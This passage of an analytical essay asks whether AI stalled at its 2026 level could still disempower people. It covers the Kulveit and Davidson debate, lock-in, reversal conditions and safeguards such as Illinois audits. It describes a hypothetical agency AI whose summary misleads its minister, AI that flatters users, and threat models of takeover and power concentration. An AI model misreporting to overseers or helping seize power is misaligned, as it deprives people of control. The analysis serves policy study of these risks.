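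Governments also need people to carry out orders, and those people sometimes refuse. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 demonstrators marched through Leipzig, and the East German authorities, who had armed forces ready, let them pass. A fully automated army would have no soldiers who might refuse. An army with the AI of 2026 could automate much of its targeting and planning, but it would still need people to repair vehicles, guard buildings and hold a city.

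A government can automate much of its administration without making citizens economically unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state in which AI systems draft laws, advise politicians on them and apply them, until people can hardly deal with the state without an AI system of their own. Tools that the Home Office and the Scottish Government have tried can already do parts of this. If AI stopped improving, citizens would still matter as taxpayers, but they might lose the ability to understand what the government is doing.

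Surveillance could also grow a lot after a halt. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, needed roughly 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informants to watch about 16 million people. A government that used a language model to read 1,000 words a day from each of 16 million people would need to process about 21 billion tokens a day. At $0.18 per million tokens, the price that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had reached by early 2025, this would cost less than $4,000 a day.

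The model would make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, the police would have 16,000 innocent people to look into. They couldn't follow up most of these cases, and would still need people to make arrests. But a government may be able to discourage a strike without arresting everyone, just by identifying the few people organising it.

### Producing culture and consuming it

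Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture has always depended on living, working people. Ideas that stop people from working or raising families usually do badly, because the groups that hold them shrink or become poor. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids its members to have children, had several thousand members in the 19th century and has only a handful today. If machines did all the work, a society could adopt such ideas without getting poorer, so ideas that harmed people might spread much further.

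Weak oversight leads to disempowerment only if machines replace people in nearly all work, so a plateau in AI progress would mostly prevent it. A country that still depends on human electricians, for example, would notice the harm if it persuaded them to stop working. But culture can change in harmful ways before that replacement happens, since people already adopt ideas that make them miserable without bankrupting them.

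AI can also produce most cultural works while people remain the main audience. In November 2025 the music service Deezer reported that about a third of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated, but these accounted for only about 0.5% of listening. People had so far kept most of their influence over what succeeded as listeners, even though they had lost most of their influence as makers of the music. Music may be a favourable case, because people can tell fairly quickly whether they enjoy a song, whereas they can't easily tell whether an AI-written summary of a new law is any good.

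Companionship and advice from AI could influence people more than the number of AI-generated songs. If millions of people discussed politics with the same few models, a small bias in those models could shift opinion without anyone noticing. This could happen without the models improving. Whoever chose the models' instructions could gain influence over many people, even while everyone else remained employable.

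### People can be indispensable and still powerless

People can be ignored even when their work is still needed. After the Black Death killed perhaps 40% of England's population, labourers were scarce. Parliament tried to hold wages down with the Statute of Labourers in 1351, but wages rose anyway and serfdom gradually disappeared. Later, in much of eastern Europe, landlords who were short of labour tied peasants to the land instead. In 1976, the historian Robert Brenner used this contrast to argue that the outcome depended not only on scarcity but also on how well peasants could organise against their landlords.

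Implicit alignment therefore depends partly on people's ability to withhold cooperation together. Surveillance threatens this ability even when the state needs every one of them. AI also threatens it in particular occupations. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won limits on the studios' use of AI, partly because the studios couldn't replace them. If software handles 90% of a benefits office's claims, a strike by its staff holds up only the other 10%. The wage model suggests that electricians might gain bargaining power from the same technology, but they wouldn't necessarily use that power to help caseworkers.

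Many people have never had much of this protection. A benefits agency doesn't depend on the work of a disabled claimant, and an immigration office can run without any particular asylum seeker. These people depend on explicit control, such as appeals, courts and other people's votes. Robodebt's victims were benefit recipients, and the scheme ran for four years even though Australia still needed workers and taxpayers. After a halt, weak oversight would probably hurt people like them first, while most citizens noticed little.

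### How strongly losses reinforce each other

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses to spread because each system normally helps to correct the others. Voters can use the state to restrain a company, and journalists can expose the state. If companies used their wealth to weaken regulation, and the media depended on AI from those same companies, people would have fewer ways to respond. Institutions that rely on the same models may also fail together, as Sienicki and Sienicki note.

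But reinforcement doesn't always lead to collapse. Suppose each institution directly loses a share b of its ability to correct mistakes, and each percentage point lost elsewhere costs it another c points. The total loss x then satisfies x = b + c·x, so

x = b / (1 − c)

If the direct loss is 10%, the total loss is about 14% when c is 0.3, 20% when c is 0.5, 50% when c is 0.8, and 100% when c is 0.9. Premise 5 is true in a weak sense whenever c is above zero, but the six-premise argument needs both b and c to be large.

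If AI keeps improving, b could approach 100% in every institution without any reinforcement. After a halt, cheaper computing and skill loss could still raise b, and shared suppliers could raise c, but the existing systems limit how far either can rise. Resistance lowers c. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes risks worse.

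Nobody knows what b and c are for any real society. Kulveit and colleagues list tipping points among the things researchers should look for. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that even for military AI alone, researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Without such a framework, confidence that losses will cascade is no better supported than confidence that they won't.

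### Four outcomes

People sometimes use "loss of control" for outcomes of very different severity. The mildest is weaker oversight, where reviewers let more wrong decisions through, but a manager, court or legislature can still order a change and get it. Nearly all the evidence on reviewers, programmers and benefit systems concerns this outcome.

A single institution could also become impossible to control. Suppose a minister orders a benefits agency to stop using its software, and the agency can't, because nobody remembers how to pay claimants without it. Michigan's agency was partly in this position with MiDAS. It stopped the software's automatic fraud findings within two years but still hadn't replaced the software after ten. A society can survive this as long as its other institutions work, for example by setting up a new agency alongside the old one.

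Power could also become concentrated in a few people. A president or the owners of a few companies might use AI to govern with far fewer officials, leaving fewer people who could refuse an order. Most citizens might then have no influence at all. Some humans would still be in control, but for everyone else this could be as bad as rule by machines and last just as long.

The conclusion of the six-premise argument is that all of humanity, including the president and the owners, would permanently lose influence and have no realistic way to regain it. If AI stopped improving at its 2026 level, the machines would still need people to run power stations, make chips and fix roofs, and those people could in principle refuse. They might not, because they would also depend on the machines. Refusing could hurt them and would be hard to coordinate, but they would still have the power to do it.

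If AI stops improving, weaker oversight seems likely and the loss of one institution seems plausible. Concentrated power would require some people to pursue it, or at least not resist it, which isn't hard to imagine. It would be hardest for humanity to lose its influence permanently, because even the people who benefit from everyone else's weakness would have to lose power.

### Davidson's objection

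Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought who studies how AI could concentrate power, raised a similar objection to the original theory in 2025. He thought the theory's convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI (AI that doesn't pursue what its users or developers want) or end with power concentrated in a few people. He guessed that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

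Davidson accepts that human work might lose its economic value, but argues that people would still own companies, AI systems could invest for them, and governments could tax what the AI systems earned. Only a small fraction of people own much capital, so he expects great inequality, but some humans would still hold the wealth. As long as they did, they would also decide which cultural products succeeded. He finds it especially hard to see how the heads of governments and AI companies would lose power. There might be only a few dozen of them, they would have honest and extremely capable AI advisers, and they would have strong reasons to make a deal before they lost control.

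Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. He also thinks wealth offers less protection against cultural influence than Davidson assumes, because culture shapes what consumers want. His example is Elon Musk, whose opinions appear to be influenced by anonymous social media accounts, some run by people with perhaps a ten-millionth of his money. But his main disagreement is about who would control AI in government. He expects such systems to serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. If they served the president personally, the result would be a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would fight.

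David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, added that people who can still work won't starve if their savings are stolen, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension might. He also pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in the leading private AI companies. Another participant answered that such investment restrictions would limit AI systems at least as much as people. If so, the restrictions would help the few humans allowed to invest, which again leads to concentrated power.

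David Krueger, another co-author, thinks it is a very weak objection that the argument relies on misalignment, because he doesn't think current systems are aligned. Even leaders who understand the danger might accept a bargain that keeps them rich and powerful for a century before their AI takes over. Others would then have to accept similar bargains to keep up. Leaders could also fail to cooperate because they couldn't agree on how to divide the benefits. Krueger's deeper worry is that safe AI may perform worse than unsafe AI. As with the ten firms that all cut review, competition would then stop people from using safe AI even if they knew how to build it.

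In his original post, Davidson also tried to write the strongest case against his own view. In this scenario, hundreds of companies compete to sell AI products, and customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People adopt ideologies that justify handing over control, and those who object fall behind. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it less likely than a deliberate seizure of power by people or AI.

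Both sides were arguing about a world where machines can do nearly everything. If AI stopped improving before then, people would keep their wages and the protection that Duvenaud describes, and humanity's control would not depend on a few shareholders. But Davidson would lose one of his best counterarguments, because nobody would have superhuman advisers or millions of superhuman researchers working on alignment. If Krueger is right that current systems aren't aligned, organisations would be left with those systems, and people would have to work around their faults.

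Kulveit's point about institutions does not depend on further progress in AI. Suppose a benefits agency instructs its AI system to reduce the backlog. The minister asks for a summary of how claimants are doing, and the same system writes one based on the agency's targets. Nobody has designed it to deceive her, and it does what the agency wants. She could still change its instructions, but first she would have to learn that something was wrong. She could therefore lose effective control of this one agency while humanity as a whole remained firmly in power.

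### Kings who kept the title

Kulveit illustrated his reply with the British monarchy. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes in the king's name, as its predecessors have done since about the 13th century. Medieval kings had a great deal of say in what those taxes were and could spend the money, but the present king has no say in the taxes and cannot spend the revenue. Duvenaud made the same comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin, and asked how kings who had once owned everything became figureheads.

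The British monarchy is also an example of nominal oversight. A bill passed by Parliament needs the monarch's assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since Queen Anne in 1708. A reviewer with that record could hardly claim to control the result. The monarch still has the legal power to refuse, but would probably lose that power by trying to use it.

One participant in the exchange with Davidson objected that kings didn't lose power gradually or peacefully. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed. James II lost his throne, and his successors accepted tighter limits. The American colonies left after a war, and France executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers without a fight because they knew they could otherwise be removed by force. On this reading, the equivalent for AI would be violent takeovers in some countries, followed by surrender in others,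 which is close to the sudden scenario that Kulveit and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Another participant doubted that medieval kings had been so powerful. They depended on wealthy nobles, who could remove a king they disliked. The nobles put up with a king partly because his court could settle their disputes. That reason for having a king disappeared when kings started to acquire the absolute power they had always claimed.

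Whichever history is right, the power went to other people. Parliament had an army and members who wanted to decide on taxes. The only comparable parties behind a language model from 2026 are the companies and officials who control it. So the example is evidence that those in charge could become figureheads while somebody less visible takes over, but much weaker evidence that humans as a whole could lose power.

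Duvenaud also mentioned the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. Their decline was also slow. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners still made up more than half of Britain's richest men until about 1880, and some of them had grown richer from coal and city land. They lost their leading position because industry kept growing for more than a century, and they might have kept it if the technology had stopped improving halfway through.

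### Accumulative risk

It may be easier to defend the weaker conclusion that weak oversight leaves institutions less able to cope with other shocks, even if it doesn't disempower anyone by itself. Weak oversight could then be one of the harms in what Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls an accumulative risk, where many smaller harms gradually reduce society's ability to recover until some event triggers a collapse. The paper contrasts this with decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence.

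Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate almost impossible, insecure household devices give criminals a way into critical systems, and surveillance has undermined trust in government. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that are struggling at home can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

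Some of this would require better AI than that of 2026, but the mechanism doesn't. A trigger unrelated to AI, such as a pandemic or a solar storm, could do similar damage to a society that could no longer run its hospitals or power grids by hand.

Suppose a serious shock has a 5% chance of happening each year, and institutions fail to contain 2% of such shocks. The chance of at least one uncontained disaster in 30 years is then about 3%. If weaker oversight and lost skills raised the failure rate to 10%, that chance would rise to about 14%, even if shocks were no more common. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a modest loss of competence in ordinary years could matter a lot over decades.

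Kasirzadeh discusses the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks spread, but it is also evidence that societies recover, since most economies were growing again within a year or two. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker reading, in which the accumulated harm leads to a catastrophe but not an existential one. If AI stops improving, this seems more reasonable than the existential reading.

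The supposed plateau could also turn out to be a pause. By the time AI started improving again, governments might have spent twenty years cutting reviewers, and companies might have stopped training people who could evaluate a model without another model's help. In Sienicki and Sienicki's notation, C_AI would start to rise after C_control had been falling for two decades. A system that would have been manageable in 2026 might then be dangerous, because organisations would already have given its predecessor access to their accounts, files and machinery.

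## Whether societies would take decisions back

A long halt in AI progress would also give people time to repair their institutions, but according to premise 6, lock-in would keep them from using that time.

### Four conditions for reversal

An institution can realistically take a decision back from an AI system if four conditions hold:

1. Someone notices the harm.
2. Someone has the authority to act on it.
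3. A working alternative exists, such as trained staff or another system.
4. Nobody who could act loses too much by moving first.

One missing condition can block a reversal. Robodebt's victims noticed the harm years before anyone with authority stopped it, and Michigan's agency wanted to replace MiDAS but had no alternative.

Premise 6 is about permanence, though, and a condition that fails this year may hold in ten years. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that all four conditions hold and somebody takes the decision back. The chance that the AI system still makes the decision after 50 years is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the yearly chance instead starts at 5% but shrinks by a tenth every year, because skilled staff retire and the institution builds more of its work around the system, there is a 60% chance that the institution never takes the decision back. The numbers are invented, but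 the comparison suggests that lock-in depends mostly on whether the conditions for reversal keep getting worse.

### How a plateau changes the odds

In some ways, a plateau would make it easier for societies to take decisions back. Lawmakers currently write rules for models that developers will have replaced before the rules apply. Illinois, for example, passed an AI safety law in 2026, but most of its duties start in January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator, complained that a proposed three-year limit on state AI laws would last "a lifetime in AI". If AI stopped improving, three years would be an ordinary delay.

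Researchers could also study the same system for years, and agencies could retrain staff to deal with its known faults. How much this helps depends on whether the faults are predictable. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July talk published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan points out that an agent with 70% accuracy might succeed on the same 70% of tasks every time, or might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. An office could learn which files to give to people in the first case, but not in the second, even after a decade of study. His team found that agents' accuracy had risen dramatically over about two years, while their reliability, which includes this kind of consistency, had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

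A plateau could also make people less alarmed. In 2026 each new model brought news coverage and warnings. Ten years after a halt, the system that assesses benefit claims might attract as little interest as payroll software, and new staff would never have worked in the office without it.

Meanwhile, the office would adapt its work to the software. Because a language model can read letters, the office might stop using forms with fixed fields. After ten years, its records would consist of millions of letters that no person had time to read. Legislators might also write more complicated rules, since the software could apply forty exceptions as easily as four. Even a caseworker who had kept all her skills might then need two hours for a claim that used to take twenty minutes.

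Jedlička uses railways to show how past choices of this kind can trap a whole industry. The United States once had more than twenty incompatible track gauges, and it makes little sense for a railway to change its gauge if its neighbours keep theirs. But people can sometimes escape by acting together. In 1886 the railways of the American South agreed on a date and converted more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. Neighbouring railways already used a gauge that worked, and everybody could see which one to choose. An agency that wanted to leave its AI supplier might have neither advantage.

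### Narayanan and Kapoor on control

Narayanan and Kapoor are much more optimistic about people's ability to stay in charge, whether or not AI keeps improving. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI does good or harm when organisations deploy it, not when developers build it. In between, people make many decisions, such as what a hospital buys, what an insurer covers and what a regulator allows. Each decision is a chance to limit the system, and the system can't remove those limits by getting better at its task. They think people can control AI without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals, and that such control doesn't look particularly hard.

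In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Doctors who left diagnosis to a chatbot would risk malpractice claims and breach professional codes.

In his talk, Narayanan predicts that much future work will consist of operating, understanding and controlling machines, as a crane operator does. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody understands well enough to take responsibility for. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work. If AI makes that part ten times faster, the whole job takes 70% as long, and people spend about 95% of that time on deciding and delivering. On this view, automation leaves people with the parts of the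 job that keep them in control.

But an employer can also skip the delivery work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes as output grew. Unlike a crane operator, who knows immediately when a load has dropped, an office that stops checking refusals may not discover its mistakes for years.

Narayanan acknowledges that people can lose control in this way. He warns against treating agents as black boxes, and against a "dependence spiral" in which someone uses AI for tasks they haven't mastered and then loses what little skill they had. He spends about ten hours a week learning new topics and ways of working, a choice open to a professor but not to a caseworker with two minutes per file.

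Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, so it is a better argument that people could keep control than that they will. Their own example of air traffic control shows that institutions can leave an obvious problem unfixed even when someone has the authority to fix it and a better alternative exists.

### Jedlička's critique of gradual scenarios

Jedlička, writing in August 2026, gives a different reason to doubt that people would let themselves lose control. He argues that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, describe feedback that makes harms worse but leave out feedback that would slow them down. People in these scenarios mostly watch as their influence shrinks. He expects real people to form opinions about what is happening, organise and fight back.

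Those opinions can affect events even when they are wrong. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and workers may organise against AI because they blame it for layoffs that had another cause. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise more easily than workers hit by earlier automation. Jedlička also expects countries to respond differently. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while China's government tightly controls both the technology and public debate about it.

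Workers who tried to reverse mechanization had mixed results. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the British government sent in troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The government also severely punished the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines didn't return on the old scale for some time.

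The critique is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and give reasons to doubt it. Conflict could also end badly. Jedlička accepts that a government could crush an uprising and strengthen the existing order for decades. He also imagines people whose livelihoods depend on AI forming a political bloc to defend it. And he warns that although societies have often escaped technological traps, there is no guarantee they will again.

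A plateau would remove one source of opposition. Jedlička thinks the expectation of superhuman AI could provoke a social upheaval before any such system exists. If everyone knew that AI had stopped improving, the fear of superhuman AI would fade, and opponents would have to rely on ordinary grievances, such as lost jobs and wrongly refused claims.

The critique seems strongest on divergence between countries. If one country keeps human assessors, others can compare its error rates with their own and ask its staff to train new assessors. Laws and languages differ, so this wouldn't be easy, but it is far better than having nobody left to ask. Humanity as a whole would permanently lose control only if every country that had kept human assessors also gave them up.

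### When one institution's losses weaken another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a country that keeps people in charge may give up some of the economic benefits of AI, so the most powerful economies could end up being those where people have the least influence. If AI stopped improving at its 2026 level, this competitive pressure would probably be modest, because the available agents couldn't produce enough growth to leave cautious countries far behind.

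Their more general answer, that a failure in one institution can spread to others, applies even without much growth. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to influence laws and public attitudes. Attempts to repair one institution can also increase reliance on another. State support for people who have lost their jobs to AI protects their incomes but makes them dependent on the state. Limits on AI also tend to be costly, and the more they cost, the more companies gain by getting round them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps.

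American politics in 2025 and 2026 gives some support to both sides. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI systems used in important decisions about jobs, housing, credit and insurance. It was one of the few American laws aimed directly at delegated decisions. The AI company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

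But industry also lost some of these fights. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Opposition can slow the loss of control, though opponents in Colorado won a law and then lost much of it within two years.

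### Slow correction before AI

Institutions corrected mistakes badly before they had AI, which also supports premise 6. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, using evidence from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. For most of that time, courts had to presume that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the defendants had little chance of obtaining any. *Computer Weekly* reported their complaints in 2009. A High Court judge ruled in 2019 that the system had been unreliable, and Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024. The Post Office was still using Horizon in 2025 because its attempts to replace the system had run into problems.

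The victims won in the end, so Horizon is evidence of slow correction rather than permanent lock-in. But a two-decade delay is long enough to make correction harder, because an office that stopped hiring would have lost half of its assessors by then.

### Illinois's independent audits

Governments have started adding checks on AI developers. Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first American state law to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. The House passed it by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, with support from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

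The audit requirement covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Under the version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework and the law, and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

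Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from making companies document their safety processes to making them show that the processes work. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without established national standards. This worry is reasonable, but it would be less serious if AI stopped improving, because auditors could spend years developing standards for systems that changed little.

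The audits would do little about the kind of harm in the six-premise argument. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, so ten thousand wrong refusals by a benefits office wouldn't count. The Act also regulates developers, not the organisations that use their models, and it gives private citizens no right to sue. The attorney general can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of that revenue.

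So far the law has only added a procedure, which doesn't start until 2028. It could become effective oversight of developers if auditors find real failures and the state acts on them. It doesn't give a caseworker any more time or power to correct the system she uses.

The law shows how governments can reduce the disadvantage of regulating first. Illinois, California and New York have about 20% of the US population, but lawmakers estimate that they make up 40% of the country's AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). A developer is unlikely to give up that many customers to avoid an audit.

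### Voters and unions

Voters can also press governments to act. In an NBC exit poll for the American midterm elections of November 2026, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many incoming committee chairs promised investigations. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of these incoming chairs were lobbying against a special committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

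The election is evidence against the idea that people would fail to notice AI. However, a voter angry about a data centre near her house may not be worried about how officials review benefit claims. The election hasn't yet restored effective oversight of anything, and it had led to no new procedures by December 2026. It did give people who wanted to act more authority to do so.

Unions have won more specific concessions. American video game performers went on strike from July 2024 to June 2025, partly over digital replicas of their voices and movements. Their new contract requires companies to get a performer's consent for a replica and to tell the performer how it will be used. Performers can also suspend that consent during a strike, so studios can't use the replicas to create new material.

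This protects the performers' ability to withhold their work, so it is more than a procedure. But it isn't oversight of an AI system's decisions. It also depends on studios needing the performers' work, and a benefit claimant has no similar leverage.

### A bank that kept its staff

Commonwealth Bank of Australia's reversal of 45 call-centre job cuts shows how easy it can be to take work back at an early stage. When the bank announced the cuts in July 2025, it said its voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank admitted that the jobs weren't redundant, apologised, and let the employees choose whether to stay.

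All four conditions held. Staff noticed the problem within weeks because the phones kept ringing, and the bank had full authority over its staffing. The people who could do the work were still there, and keeping 45 of them cost a large bank very little. If the calls had been automated for twenty years, the bank would have had to find and train new people before it could return the work to staff.

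The reversal restored the bank's capacity to answer calls, but because the dispute was about jobs, it didn't give staff a new role in checking what the bot told customers. Klarna's return to hiring had a similar limit. It gave customers a better chance of reaching a person, which helps those with unusual problems, but customers had no reason to ask for a person if they believed a wrong answer from the AI.

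### Safeguards and what they would fix

Organisations can prepare for a reversal before they need one. The table compares four safeguards with the conditions for taking a decision back.

| Safeguard | Someone notices the harm | Someone has authority | An alternative works | Moving first is affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested manual fallback | Sometimes, when staff work through the files | No | Yes, if staff practise | Helps, by shortening the disruption |
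| Right of appeal | Only if people know they have grounds | Yes, usually one case at a time | No | No |
| Supplier exit clause | No | Helps, by letting the buyer leave | Partly, by preserving the data | Helps, by limiting fees |
| Published error and override rates | Yes, if someone measures them properly | No | No | A little, by giving reformers evidence |

Staff must be able to handle enough of the work by hand for turning off an AI system to be practical. Suppose an office uses an AI system to decide all 1,000 claims it receives each week, and its staff could decide 300 by hand. If a minister turns the system off for six weeks, 4,200 claims pile up. If the office can then decide 1,200 claims a week with the repaired system, it needs another 21 weeks to clear the backlog. A minister who expects half a year of complaints may leave a faulty system running. If staff could decide 600 claims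 a week by hand, the backlog would be 2,400 claims and would take 12 weeks to clear.

The office could also make provisional payments to people whose claims it hadn't yet processed. Some of that money would go to people who weren't entitled to it, but turning off the software wouldn't cause anyone to miss their rent. The office would have to try the plan, for instance for one week a year, to find out whether it works. Mandatory practice for staff would help too, although a few skilled people can't replace a whole system in an emergency.

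An appeals tribunal can order an office to change a decision, but it sees only the cases that people appeal. If an office wrongly refuses 40 people and a tenth of them appeal, the tribunal hears from four. The tribunal would help more people if its rulings were public and the office had to recheck similar cases.

Exit clauses can require a supplier to return an agency's records in a format that other software can read, help with the move, and keep the old model available for appeals. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, already gives customers of cloud services a right to switch providers and take their data. An agency that uses this right still needs another supplier or staff who can do the work. Switching AI suppliers may leave its staff just as unable to do the work themselves.

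A low override rate can mean that the system makes few errors or that reviewers miss many of them. An office that publishes its override rate therefore also needs to publish how many deliberately planted errors its reviewers catch.

These safeguards do little for a firm whose rivals save money by skipping them. Such a firm needs a rule that also binds its competitors. In late 2026, Congress was considering such a rule for AI developers, the FRONTIER Act. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on audits and incident reports. In November, one of its sponsors proposed letting stronger state laws stand, which would allow a state to act before the others.

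Delay can also make decisions harder to take back. An office that writes a manual procedure two years after AI stops improving can ask its assessors how they used to do the job. If it waits twenty-five years, it may have to work out the procedure from the software.
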